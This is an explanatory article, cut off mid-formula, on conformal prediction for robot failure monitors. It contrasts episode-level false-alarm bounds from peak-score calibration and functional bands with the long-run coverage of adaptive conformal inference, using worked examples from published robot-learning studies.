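# Failure alarms on robots: false-alarm guarantees for a whole episode and long-run coverage from adaptive conformal inference

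## What does a failure monitor promise, and what are the two guarantees?

A failure monitor is a program that watches a robot carry out a task and raises an alarm when the attempt begins to look like a failure. Robots that learn from human demonstrations need one because they fail in ways that nobody listed beforehand. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows one learned controller failing at the simple task of putting a square nut on a peg. It drops the nut early, drops it late, leaves it tilted, or never picks it up.

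An alarm can stop the robot or call a person over, but a false one interrupts an attempt that would have worked. Developers therefore want to know in advance how often false alarms will happen, and many use conformal prediction, a statistical method that converts a set of past scores into a threshold with a stated error rate. Two such guarantees matter for robots. One bounds the probability that a successful attempt contains any alarm. The other, from a method called adaptive conformal inference, fixes the fraction of errors over a long run of time steps, for any sequence of data. Both use α for the error rate, so they are easy to confuse.

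### A robot that folds a towel

Xu and colleagues tested their monitor on a two-armed robot that folds a red towel. Both arms fold the towel along its short side, the right arm folds it again along the long side, and the robot then pushes it to the corner of the table. One attempt, from the start to success, failure or a time limit, is an episode (also called a "rollout" or "trajectory" in robotics papers). Suppose an episode lasts 200 time steps. This is realistic, since the average time to completion in the same group's simulated tasks ranged from 116 to 505 steps.

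The policy is the learned program that turns the robot's observations, here camera images and the state of its arms, into its next movements. At each step the monitor computes a score, a single number that should be higher the more the attempt looks like a failure. The score that did best in these tests comes from a network trained only on successful demonstrations. The network maps familiar observations to points near the center of a bell curve and tends to map unfamiliar ones far from it, and the score is the squared distance from the center. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score exceeds a threshold. In one towel-folding episode, this happened just as the second fold failed.

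A false alarm is an alarm in an episode that succeeds, or would have succeeded if left alone. A missed failure is a failed episode with no alarm early enough to act on. Papers differ slightly in how they count these. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) counts a false alarm if the score exceeds the threshold at any point in a successful episode. It counts a detection only if the score is above the threshold at or after the moment when human annotators judged the failure to have begun.

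Conformal guarantees for monitors usually cover only false alarms, because developers usually calibrate on successful episodes. A monitor can meet such a guarantee and still miss many failures, as the surgical results from Huang and colleagues show. They calibrated a monitor for each of two cameras in the same way, with the false-alarm limit α set at 5%, and tested both on 80 successful and 320 failed episodes. The monitor using the camera on the robot's wrist raised false alarms in 2.5% of the successes and caught 95.6% of the failures. The monitor using the fixed camera raised no false alarms but caught only 46.2% of the failures.

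### Setting the threshold by ranks

A raw score has no natural scale, so nobody can tell from a threshold of, say, 3.7 how often successful episodes will cross it. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that an anomaly detector's false-alarm rate at a given threshold is typically unclear until the system is in use.

Conformal prediction avoids the problem by using only the rank of a new value among N values from past cases, called the calibration set. The assumption is that all N + 1 values are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable, though they are not independent (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*).

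If the values are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new one is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to N + 1. Now set the threshold at the k-th smallest calibration value, with

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The new value exceeds this threshold only if its rank among all N + 1 values is higher than k. There are N + 1 − k such ranks, each with probability 1/(N + 1), so

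P(new value > threshold) = (N + 1 − k)/(N + 1) ≤ α.

Ties can only lower the probability, because an alarm requires a score strictly above the threshold. The argument doesn't depend on how good the score is, so even a useless score gets a valid threshold.

Huang and colleagues used the smallest calibration set that works at 5%. For each task they ran 19 successful episodes, took the highest score in each and sorted these 19 peaks. Here k = ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the threshold is the largest peak. A twentieth successful episode has a one in twenty chance of having the highest peak of all, which gives the 5% false-alarm rate. With 18 episodes, k is still 19 but there are only 18 peaks, so the only valid threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the general minimum as N ≥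 (1 − α)/α, which comes to 19 episodes for 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. For the towel task on a physical robot, Xu and colleagues had 30 successful episodes for calibration, too few for 1%.

The "+ 1" in the formula is easy to forget, but without it the threshold can be too low. With 100 calibration values and α at 5%, rounding up 100 × 0.95 gives the 95th smallest value, which a new value exceeds with probability 6/101, or nearly 6%. The correct formula gives the 96th smallest, which a new value exceeds with probability 5/101, or just under 5%.

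This probability is averaged over the random draw of both the calibration episodes and the new episode, so statisticians call the guarantee "marginal". Lindemann and colleagues explain that, for a robot, the bound holds on average over runs and does not describe any individual run.

### Three statements at one level

The rank argument's guarantee depends on what we rank. The score at step t is sₜ, and the threshold is qₜ, which may vary from step to step. The error indicator eₜ is 1 if sₜ > qₜ and 0 otherwise.

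Ranking the highest score of each whole episode gives the episode-level guarantee. For a new successful episode of 200 steps,

P(eₜ = 1 for at least one t from 1 to 200) ≤ α.

The probability that a successful towel-folding contains an alarm at any step is at most α. Work on robot monitors usually states the guarantee in this form. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) bounds the probability of a false alarm at any point during a new successful trajectory. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also calibrates on the peak of each episode, with α at 10%. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) covers vision-language-action models, policies that also take an instruction in words. It gives the same bound for a functional band, which is a threshold that varies over the episode.

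Ranking the scores at a single step gives the per-step guarantee. Take the scores of the N calibration episodes at step 80, set q₈₀ by the formula, and repeat for every other step. Then

P(eₜ = 1) ≤ α for each t.

Under the per-step guarantee, the chance that the score is too high at step 80 is at most α, and so is the chance at step 81. The episode-level guarantee implies this, since a successful episode without any alarm has none at step 80. The per-step guarantee does not imply the episode-level one. It implies only that the probability of any alarm during the episode is at most the sum of the 200 per-step probabilities. With α at 5%, that bound is 10, which is useless because a probability is never above 1. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves a bound of this form for safety violations along a robot's path. *Safe Planning in Dynamic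 Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) divides the error level by the number of steps in advance. For the towel, that would mean 0.025% per step and, by the minimum above, at least 3,999 calibration episodes.

The long-run guarantee does not rest on ranks being equally likely. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed their method for data whose distribution drifts in an unknown way. In the version that acts on the threshold directly, the method raises the threshold a little after each step on which the score exceeded it and lowers it a little after each step on which the score did not. Let T be the number of steps so far, counted across as many episodes as the robot has run. Then

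(1/T) Σ eₜ → α as T grows,

where the sum runs over steps 1 to T. The fraction of steps with a score above the threshold settles at α. Note that α is a target here and no longer a ceiling, so that too few errors are as much a deviation as too many.

| | Episode-level | Per-step | Long-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event counted | Any alarm during a successful episode | A score above the threshold at one given step | Every score above the threshold, over all steps so far |
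| Unit | Episode | Step | Step |
| Where the probability comes from | Random draw of the calibration episodes and the new one | Random draw of the calibration episodes and the new one | Nowhere: the statement holds for every sequence |
| Assumption | Successful episodes are exchangeable | Scores at that step are exchangeable across episodes | None about how the data arise |

Counting errors by episode gives quite different results from counting them by step. Suppose the robot folds the towel successfully 100 times in a row, taking 20,000 steps, with α at 5%. The episode-level guarantee allows false alarms in 5 of the 100 episodes on average, and an episode counts once whether its score was above the threshold for one step or for fifty. Under the long-run guarantee, the score is above the threshold on roughly 1,000 steps, which could fall in any of the episodes. If some episodes fail, the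 guarantees also differ in what counts as an error. A high score during a failed fold is a correct alarm, but the long-run average still counts it as an error.

The long-run guarantee does not involve probability. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it for arbitrary sequences, including ones with no randomness, provided the scores stay within a fixed range. The guarantee covers only the average over time, which Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, describe as a weaker requirement than calibrated coverage at each point in time. They observe that the stronger requirement can be met only with some assumption about the data.

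Exchangeability is a more plausible assumption about episodes than about steps. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that measurements from a working robot tend to be correlated in time and are therefore not exchangeable. The score at step 81 is usually close to the score at step 80, so shuffling the steps of an episode would change the distribution. The paper's monitor takes one peak from each trajectory and ranks the peaks. Episodes that start afresh can reasonably be treated as exchangeable as long as the conditions stay the same.

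All three statements are called "coverage at level 1 − α". The word "coverage" comes from forecasting, where a conformal method produces a range for a future value, and the range covers the value if the value falls inside it. For a monitor, the range is every score up to the threshold, and miscoverage is a score above it. A developer who reports 95% coverage for the towel monitor could therefore mean that 95 in 100 successful episodes pass without an alarm, that the score at step 80 stays below its threshold 95 times in 100, or that the score stays below the threshold at 95% of all steps.

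The term "marginal" is also used in different senses. In *conformalForecast*, Wang and Girolimetto (2026) use "marginal validity" for a range that contains one future value at one time, whereas *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) applies "marginal coverage" to an entire future trajectory. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* shifts between senses, first saying that a practitioner should be able to expect a rule to respect α "in the long run", then giving a formula that bounds the probability of a false positive for one observation. Wang and Girolimetto distinguish the senses most carefully. They write that neither marginal validity at one time nor the correct long-run average implies that the ranges cover a whole forecast path simultaneously. For a monitor, that path corresponds to the whole episode.

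## How does calibrating on whole successful episodes bound false alarms?

Because the scores inside one episode are not exchangeable, calibration on whole episodes ranks a single number from each one, usually its peak.

### One number per episode

Let Zᵢ be the peak of episode i, the maximum of sₜ over all its steps. With a constant threshold q, some score exceeds q exactly when the highest score does. For a new successful episode, this means

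P(alarm at any step) = P(Z_new > q).

We now need to consider only each episode's peak score instead of its 200 dependent scores. If the N calibration episodes and the new one are exchangeable as whole sequences, their peaks are exchangeable too, because swapping two episodes only swaps their peaks. If q is the k-th smallest calibration peak, with k as before, the probability on the right is then at most α. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) prove the bound this way for their monitor, FIPER, in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*.

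The argument requires no assumption about how the score at one step relates to the score at the next. The score may drift slowly, jump about or stay at one value for fifty steps, because the calibration episodes have the same pattern and their peaks already include its effect. Episodes can also differ in length, since each has a single peak.

The proof requires that every episode be scored by the same rule and that the rule was not fitted to the calibration episodes. A network tends to give lower scores to episodes it was trained on than to new successes, so reusing the training episodes for calibration makes the threshold too low. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly needs separate training and calibration sets, but they used one set for both because it worked well in their experiments.

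Some scores measure an episode's distance to the calibration episodes themselves. A calibration episode would be trivially close to itself, so *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), which compares several such scores, measures each calibration episode's distance only to the others. This removes the obvious bias but doesn't quite restore the exact guarantee, because a new episode is compared with one more episode than each calibration episode was.

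A detector can be trained on any data, including failures, and still have a false-alarm bound, provided it is calibrated on successful episodes that were not used in training. For example, Huang and colleagues note that SAFE, a detector for vision-language-action models that uses the model's internal features, needs failed episodes for training.

### Why a running total needs only its final value

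STAC, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, provides the same guarantee with a cumulative score. The policies it monitors plan a short sequence of actions, execute the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap in time. At each planning step, STAC samples many plans and measures the statistical distance between the old and new plans where they overlap. It adds each distance to a running total, which grows faster when the behavior is erratic.

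Distances are never negative, so the total never falls, and its peak is its final value. STAC therefore takes the threshold from the final totals of the successful calibration episodes. If a new episode's total ends below the threshold, it was below the threshold throughout. So the probability of any alarm during the episode is the probability that the final total exceeds the threshold, which the rank argument bounds by α.

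The disadvantage is that alarms come late. The threshold must lie above the total for nearly every successful episode, so a failing episode has to accumulate about as much inconsistency as a whole successful one before it triggers an alarm. When Xu and colleagues tested STAC on putting a square nut on a peg, successful attempts took 151 steps on average, but STAC's average detection time was 352 steps. Römer and colleagues found that cumulative scores did much better on tasks where failures last far longer than successes. They concluded that these scores detect failures mainly by how long the episodes last.

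STAC is half of a monitor called Sentinel, whose other half asks a vision-language model whether the robot is making progress. Sentinel stops the robot if either half raises a warning, and the two together caught over 97% of failures. The proof bounds only STAC's false alarms, so the vision-language model can add more. These can be frequent. Huang and colleagues tested an uncalibrated monitor of this type, and it raised alarms in 12.5% of successful episodes with one camera and 16.2% with the other.

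FIPER combines two calibrated monitors and raises an alarm only when an observation score and an action score are both too high at the same step. A false alarm then requires a false alarm from each monitor, so the bound remains α. If either score alone could trigger the alarm, the two bounds would add up to 2α.

### A threshold that follows the episode

A constant threshold can miss unusual scores when the normal score varies over the task. Suppose the towel monitor's score is usually about 2 while the arms approach, 6 during the folds and 2 while the robot pushes the towel to the corner. Calibrating on each episode's peak score might put the threshold at 7.5. A score of 5 during the final push would then raise no alarm, even though it would be very unusual for that part of the task.

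A functional band solves this with a threshold that rises and falls with the typical score. Xu and colleagues use one in their monitor, FAIL-Detect, following a statistical method for predicting whole curves. The construction has five steps:

1. Split the successful episodes into two groups, A and B.
2. Using group A only, compute the mean score μₜ at each step and a positive width profile wₜ.
3. For each episode in group B, compute its largest scaled deviation above the mean, D = maxₜ (sₜ − μₜ)/wₜ.
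4. Sort these deviations and let h be the k-th smallest, with k = ⌈(N_B + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where N_B is the number of episodes in group B.
5. Set the threshold at step t to qₜ = μₜ + h·wₜ.

A new episode's score exceeds qₜ at some step if and only if its largest deviation, D_new, exceeds h. The mean and the width profile come from group A alone, so the deviations in group B and D_new are exchangeable. The probability of any alarm during the new episode is therefore at most α.

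The band is thus the peak method applied to a rescaled score, and the two are identical when μₜ = 0 and wₜ = 1. In the towel example, a constant width of 1 and h = 1.5 give thresholds of 3.5, 7.5 and 3.5 for the three phases, so the score of 5 during the final push now triggers an alarm.

Developers can choose any width profile, as long as they use only group A to set it. Xu and colleagues tried a constant, which shifts the mean curve upward by a fixed amount, and a profile based on the largest deviation in group A at each step, leaving out extreme episodes. The second makes the band wider where successful attempts differ most. Both keep the false-alarm bound, but the choice can change how many failures the monitor catches. The formula in their appendix subtracts the score from the mean, which is presumably a misprint because it would measure dips instead of rises. Römer and colleagues use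 the absolute deviation, which also counts dips and so can only make the band wider.

Splitting the data requires more episodes because only group B counts toward the minimum calibration size. A 5% limit requires at least 19 episodes in group B, plus whatever group A needs. A band also compares each step with the same step in other episodes, so if the robot succeeds at a grasp only on its second try, every later step runs behind the mean profile. The guarantee still holds if such retries are as common in calibration as in use, but they increase h and loosen the whole band. Long episodes are also a problem because few calibration episodes reach their late steps. Römer and colleagues note that episodes of different lengths may need padding, and suggest a constant threshold for tasks that a robot can complete on several different schedules.

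### What the calibrated monitors achieved

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four tasks in simulation and two on a physical two-armed robot. The simulated tasks were the nut, moving a can between bins, passing a hammer from one arm to the other, and assembling a frame to hang a tool. The physical tasks were folding the towel and cleaning up a spill. They used up to 2,000 test rollouts per simulated setting and up to 50 on hardware, and set α to 5% throughout.

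Their summary measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm. With the best score in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. These averages are slightly optimistic because the best score was picked for each setting after the fact, and no single score was best everywhere. It is also hard to judge the false-alarm guarantee from them, because a balanced accuracy of 76% could mean 5% false alarms and 57% of failures caught, or 24% false alarms and 76% caught.

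In the same experiments, replacing STAC's constant threshold with a band made detection faster in all eight simulated settings. On the nut task, the average detection time fell from 352 steps to 119, which is before a typical successful episode would have ended. But weighted accuracy improved in only five settings and got worse in the other three.

Römer and colleagues ran FIPER with three thresholds on the same episodes, which allows a more direct comparison. Three tasks were simulated (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object), and two used real robots (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). They calibrated on 50 successful episodes for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The results are averages over ten false-alarm limits from 1% to 10%.

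| FIPER's threshold | Bound on any alarm in a successful episode | False alarms | Failures caught | Average alarm time, as a share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from peaks | Yes | 13% | 59% | 45% |
| Functional band | Yes | 16% | 72% | 47% |
| Set separately at each step | No | 35% | 91% | 30% |

The threshold set separately at each step catches the most failures and catches them earliest, and Römer and colleagues use it for FIPER's headline results. They say their proof doesn't apply to it. It interrupted about a third of successful episodes, although the average limit was 5.5%, because a per-step guarantee doesn't limit false alarms over a whole episode.

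The two thresholds with a proof also exceeded the false-alarm limit. Römer and colleagues attribute this to the test conditions, which often differed from those of calibration, and they suggest that separate training data and a larger calibration set might help. Their small calibration sets are also a problem because, with 10 episodes, no finite threshold can guarantee a false-alarm limit below 1/11, or 9.1%. The formula in their appendix therefore gives an infinite threshold on the two real tasks for nine of the ten limits they averaged over. An infinite threshold would catch no failures, but three competing monitors, using constant thresholds set from peaks, caught every failure on the chair task, so the thresholds in the experiment must have been lower than the formula allows.

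In the surgical tests, Huang and colleagues computed the band's template from expert demonstrations, and the band was not consistently better than the constant. For the wrist camera, the band reduced false alarms from 2.5% to zero, but detection also fell, from 95.6% to 87.5%. For the fixed camera, false alarms rose from zero to 5.0% and detection from 46.2% to 50.6%. A competing score based on the entropy of planned actions did worse with the band, as false alarms rose from zero to 17.5% and detection fell from 29.4% to 10.0%. The same bound applies to all of these monitors, so the choice between a constant and a band has to depend on how many failures each one detects.

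### The missing correction

Several papers take the plain (1 − α) quantile of the calibration values and leave out the "+ 1" in the formula for k. This hardly changes the false-alarm probability when there are hundreds of episodes. For example, FAIL-Detect's band for the simulated nut task had 629 episodes in group B, where the plain quantile gives a false-alarm probability of 5.1% and the corrected one gives 4.9%.

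The difference is larger on hardware. One of the towel bands had 23 episodes in group B. The plain 95% quantile is the 22nd smallest deviation, and a new successful episode exceeds it with probability 2/24, or 8.3%. The corrected threshold is the 23rd, which it exceeds with probability 1/24, or 4.2%. Software that interpolates between neighboring values can make the plain quantile even lower. For some bands in the spill task, Xu and colleagues had only 12 or 14 episodes in group B, too few for any finite threshold to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. A new successful episode exceeds even the largest deviation with probability 7.7% when there are 12 episodes and 6.7% when there are 14.

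Small calibration sets also make the error level α a coarse control, because many settings of α give the same threshold. When Xu and colleagues varied α between 1% and 10%, detection and false alarms changed clearly in simulation but much less on hardware.

Huang and colleagues include the correction. Römer and colleagues include it in their theorem for the constant threshold but not in the one for the band. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) are the most open about leaving it out, in *Robot-WATCHDOG*. Their monitor tracks the objects in a scene and scores how far their movements and relations depart from expert demonstrations. It uses a functional band with the plain quantile, so they describe its error level as approximate.

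That admission does little to weaken their main claim, which is about detection. After calibration, the better of their two scores reached Matthews correlation coefficients of 0.68 and 0.64 on two datasets, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The strongest competitor reached 0.22 and 0.33. Rolland and colleagues calculated these coefficients by time step, so they can't be compared directly with a false-alarm rate per episode.

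### One calibration set can be unlucky

The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but a developer calibrates once and may then use the threshold for months. That threshold's true false-alarm rate may be well above α.

The case of 19 episodes at 5% shows how far above. The threshold is the largest of the 19 peaks. Its true false-alarm rate is the share of all successful episodes whose peaks are higher. For this rate to exceed 10%, all 19 calibration peaks must have come from the lower 90% of the distribution. If the episodes are independent, the probability is

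0.9¹⁹ = 13.5%.

So about one developer in seven who follows this procedure correctly gets a monitor that interrupts more than 10% of successful episodes. By the same calculation, the false-alarm rate exceeds 5% for 38% of calibration sets and 20% for 1.4% of them. The average rate is exactly 5%, but the median is only 3.6%, because most developers get a lower rate than promised and a minority get a much higher one. A developer can't tell from the 19 episodes which group they are in.

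With more calibration episodes, the true false-alarm rate varies less around its average. With 199 episodes at 5%, the threshold is the 190th smallest peak, and the chance that the true rate exceeds 10% is below 1%. A developer who wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 5% can still use the largest peak as the threshold, but needs 59 episodes, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. The average false-alarm rate is then 1/60, or 1.7%. This is stricter than a 5% average, and the higher threshold will usually miss more failures.

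The shared threshold also affects what happens over many episodes. Suppose the robot completes M more successful episodes after calibration on 19. There is no false alarm if the highest of all 19 + M peaks is one of the original 19. Every episode is equally likely to have the highest peak, so

P(no false alarm in M successes) = 19/(19 + M).

This is 49% for M = 20 and 16% for M = 100. If each episode had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, these would be 36% and 0.6%. The expected number of false alarms is the same with or without independence, one in 20 episodes and five in 100. But with a shared threshold they cluster, because a developer with a high threshold may see none for a long time, while one with a low threshold sees them repeatedly.

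This helps when interpreting small tests. Huang and colleagues tested each task on 20 successful episodes, so a valid monitor had about an even chance of raising no false alarms on any one task. Their wrist-camera monitor raised none on three tasks and two on the fourth, placing a ring over a post. A valid monitor would raise two or more on a given task about 26% of the time, so this result doesn't suggest a problem. The entropy score's 14 false alarms in 80 episodes are harder to attribute to chance. With 19 calibration episodes per task, that many would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, although this is the worst of 14 such results in the comparison.

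The detection rate varied much less in these tests. Huang and colleagues redrew the split between 19 calibration and 20 test successes 500 times, keeping the model and the failed episodes fixed. The wrist-camera monitor detected 94.9% of failures on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. Retraining the model from four random seeds gave false-alarm rates averaging 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points.

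### What the bound takes for granted

The bound limits the probability that a successful episode triggers an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. The policy that Xu and colleagues trained for the can task succeeded 98% of the time under normal conditions. In 1,000 such episodes, a 5% limit allows an average of 49 false alarms among the 980 successes. Even if the monitor caught all 20 failures, about 70% of its alarms could be false.

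The calibration episodes must also come from the policy that the monitor will watch. Retraining the policy can change both its movements and the episodes in which it succeeds, so the old peaks may no longer be representative. Human demonstrations are an imperfect substitute because their peaks can differ from the policy's. Huang and colleagues found that the median peak was 2.2% to 8.4% lower in successful policy rollouts than in expert demonstrations, depending on the task and camera, and that the spread was narrower. Calibrating on the demonstrations would probably have made the thresholds too high, with fewer false alarms but more missed failures. With another policy or score, the thresholds could be too low instead. Robot-WATCHDOG calibrates on held-out expert demonstrations, so its approximate false-alarm level applies to a robot's own successful attempts only if they score like the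 experts'.

Finally, the conditions must stay the same as during calibration. A successful fold that starts from a crumpled towel isn't exchangeable with successful folds that started from a flat one. On hardware, Xu and colleagues found that bands calibrated under the original conditions sometimes raised alarms in most successful episodes once the starting conditions changed.

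## What does adaptive conformal inference guarantee, and why does it need no assumption about the data?

A threshold calibrated in advance stays the same when conditions change, so any false alarms the change causes will continue. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) adjusts the threshold after every step based on whether the score exceeded it. This feedback alone holds the long-run fraction of errors at a chosen level.

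### The update

In the original version by Gibbs and Candès, ACI adjusts an error level αₜ. The threshold at step t is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of recent scores, so a lower level gives a higher, looser threshold. After each step the level changes by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is again 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size.

Take a target α of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05. An error changes the level by 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.045, and a step without an error changes it by +0.005. Nine steps without an error therefore balance one error, which is the ratio that a 10% error rate requires. Here is a run with three errors in a row:

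| Step | Level αₜ | Threshold | Error? | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% quantile | No | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 89.5% quantile | Yes | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94% quantile | Yes | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5% quantile | Yes | −0.030 |
| 5 | −0.030 | Infinite | Impossible | −0.025 |
| 6 to 10 | −0.025 to −0.005 | Infinite | Impossible | 0.000 |

When the level is below 0, ACI would need a quantile above 100%, which doesn't exist, so it uses an infinite threshold. When the level is above 1, it uses a threshold below every possible score. In this run the threshold is infinite for six steps, and during those steps a monitor using it could not raise an alarm, whatever the robot did.

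A larger step size lets ACI react faster but makes the level fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005, a tenth of the value in the table, because it kept the level fairly stable while still letting the level follow changes in their data. Their theory suggests making the step size proportional to the square root of the rate at which the ideal level changes, but nobody knows that rate in advance.

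Many later papers update the threshold directly, using qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − α), instead of computing it as a quantile. The two versions behave similarly, and nearly the same proof works for both.

### The proof

The proof has two parts. The first shows that if the level starts between 0 and 1, it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each update moves the level by less than γ. When the level is below 0, the threshold is infinite, so no error can occur and the level rises. The level can therefore fall only from 0 or above, and one fall cannot take it below −γ. Similarly, a level above 1 guarantees an error, which lowers the level, so it can rise only from 1 or below and never passes 1 + γ.

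The second part adds up the updates. Over T steps the intermediate levels cancel, leaving

α_T₊₁ = α₁ + γ Σ(α − eₜ),

where the sum runs from step 1 to step T. Rearranging gives

(1/T) Σ eₜ − α = (α₁ − α_T₊₁)/(γT).

The final level lies between −γ and 1 + γ, so the numerator on the right is at most α₁ + γ and at least −(1 − α₁ + γ). Therefore

|(1/T) Σ eₜ − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as T grows, so the fraction of errors converges to α.

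With a starting level of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, the bound is 19/T, so the fraction of errors is within one percentage point of 10% after 1,900 steps. With a step size of 0.005, the bound is 181/T, and guaranteeing the same precision takes 18,100 steps.

The bound is also lopsided, because the level starts much closer to 0 than to 1. With the larger step size, the number of errors can exceed 10% of the steps by at most 3 but can fall short by as much as 19. The run above had three errors in the first four steps, which is 2.6 more than 10% of the steps.

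The proof doesn't use a probability distribution, so the guarantee holds even if the scores come from a broken sensor or from an adversary who knows the method, and even if recent scores don't help predict the next one. The proof requires only feedback after every step and the freedom to use thresholds that make an error impossible or certain.

That freedom matters most when the data are adversarial. Suppose a robot drifts slowly into trouble and its score at every step is higher than at any step before. Any finite threshold that ACI takes from past scores is then too low, so every step with a finite threshold is an error. After a few steps, ACI settles into a cycle of one error followed by nine steps with an infinite threshold, which no score can exceed. The error rate in this cycle is exactly the 10% target, but the thresholds don't predict the scores.

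Gibbs and Candès argue that mild assumptions about the data would not improve the bound much. Even if one fixed level were ideal throughout, ACI would first have to move to it from its starting level, and the errors along the way would produce a deviation of nearly the same form. A better bound would require knowing that the starting level was good.

### What the average leaves open

The theorem does not limit the probability of an error at any particular step. Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025), in *Online selective conformal inference*, note that this probability can be far from α even when the data are independent draws from one distribution. They also show that the error rate can be much higher on the steps a user cares about, even when the average over all steps is correct. For example, the average error rate for electricity prices does not hold for the hours that follow a low price.

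Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) proved a version of the first point in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*. With a constant step size, a fixed score and independent data, the probability of an error is exactly 0 at infinitely many steps and exactly 1 at infinitely many others. This happens because long runs of errors, or of steps without errors, eventually occur by chance, and each run pushes the threshold past the end of the range of scores.

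Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the correct threshold is 0.9, and we update the threshold directly with η at 0.05. Three errors in a row raise it from 0.9 to 1.035, where no error is possible. This will happen from time to time. Falling from 0.9 to 0 takes 180 steps in a row without an error, and errors become more likely as the threshold falls, so no robot will run long enough for this to happen. The practical problem is that the threshold constantly fluctuates around the correct value.

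Errors can also cluster. ACI limits this somewhat, because a run of errors ends once it has driven the level below 0. But with a starting level of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, that takes 23 errors in a row. Spreading those 23 errors over 230 steps would give the same long-run average. Whether errors are clustered or scattered makes a large difference for a monitor that stops the robot at the first alarm.

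### A correct average from useless thresholds

The third gap is that the thresholds need not be informative. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that a forecaster could get the right error rate by "cheating", without using the data. It would predict the empty set, which is always wrong, a fraction α of the time, and the set of all possible outcomes, which is always right, the rest of the time.

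A monitor could do the same by using an infinite threshold on nine steps out of ten and a threshold below every score on the tenth. It would raise an alarm on every tenth step whatever the robot did, yet exactly 10% of steps would be errors at the end of each cycle. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses such a "Trivial Predictor" as a baseline to show that a correct average proves little.

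Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, explain the problem by distinguishing the gap between the average error probability and the target from the average of the gaps at each step. The counter's average error probability equals the target of 0.1, so the first gap is zero. But its error probability is 0 on nine steps out of ten, a gap of 0.1, and 1 on the tenth, a gap of 0.9. The average of these gaps is 0.18, however long the monitor runs.

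The criticism applies to the theorem more than to ACI, which does use the scores. But the theorem applies equally to ACI and the counter, and its bound gets tighter as ACI becomes more like the counter. As the step size γ grows, the bound falls toward 1/T. At γ = 100, an error lowers the level by 90 and a step without an error raises it by 10, so the level lies between 0 and 1 on only about one step in ten. On the other steps, the threshold does not depend on the scores.

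Bastani and colleagues propose a stronger requirement, that the error rate be correct separately for each threshold value the method uses. The counter fails it because it is never wrong when its threshold is infinite and always wrong otherwise. Their algorithm tracks how each candidate threshold has performed, and it meets the requirement to within roughly 1/√n for a threshold used n times, even when an adversary chooses the data.

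Another way to rule out the counter is to measure how far each threshold is from the score, usually with the pinball loss. For a target of 10%, this loss is 0.9 times the distance when the score is above the threshold and 0.1 times the distance when it is below. The regret is the total loss minus the loss of the best fixed threshold in hindsight. If every score is 0.5 and the counter switches between thresholds of 1 and 0, its average loss is 0.09 per step, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 has no loss. The counter's regret therefore grows in proportion to time. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes this for trivial algorithms of this kind.

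ACI's threshold update is online gradient descent, a standard method for keeping regret low. But low regret doesn't imply a correct error rate. For example, if the score is constant, a threshold that approaches it from just below has almost no loss but is wrong at every step. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) shows that, under mild smoothness assumptions, having low regret on every group of steps that share a threshold value is equivalent to meeting the requirement of Bastani and colleagues.

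### Guarantees over shorter intervals

Even when the average error rate over 20,000 steps is correct, there can be long stretches with far too many errors. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, address this by running several copies of ACI in parallel, each with its own step size. Their experiments used eight step sizes, from 0.001 to 0.128. The method weights the copies by their recent pinball loss and combines their levels, so large step sizes get more weight after an abrupt change and small ones get more when conditions are stable.

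The guarantee covers every interval of a chosen length. With suitable settings, the average loss over an interval of L steps exceeds that of the ideal levels by at most a constant multiple of

√(log L / L) + √(V / L),

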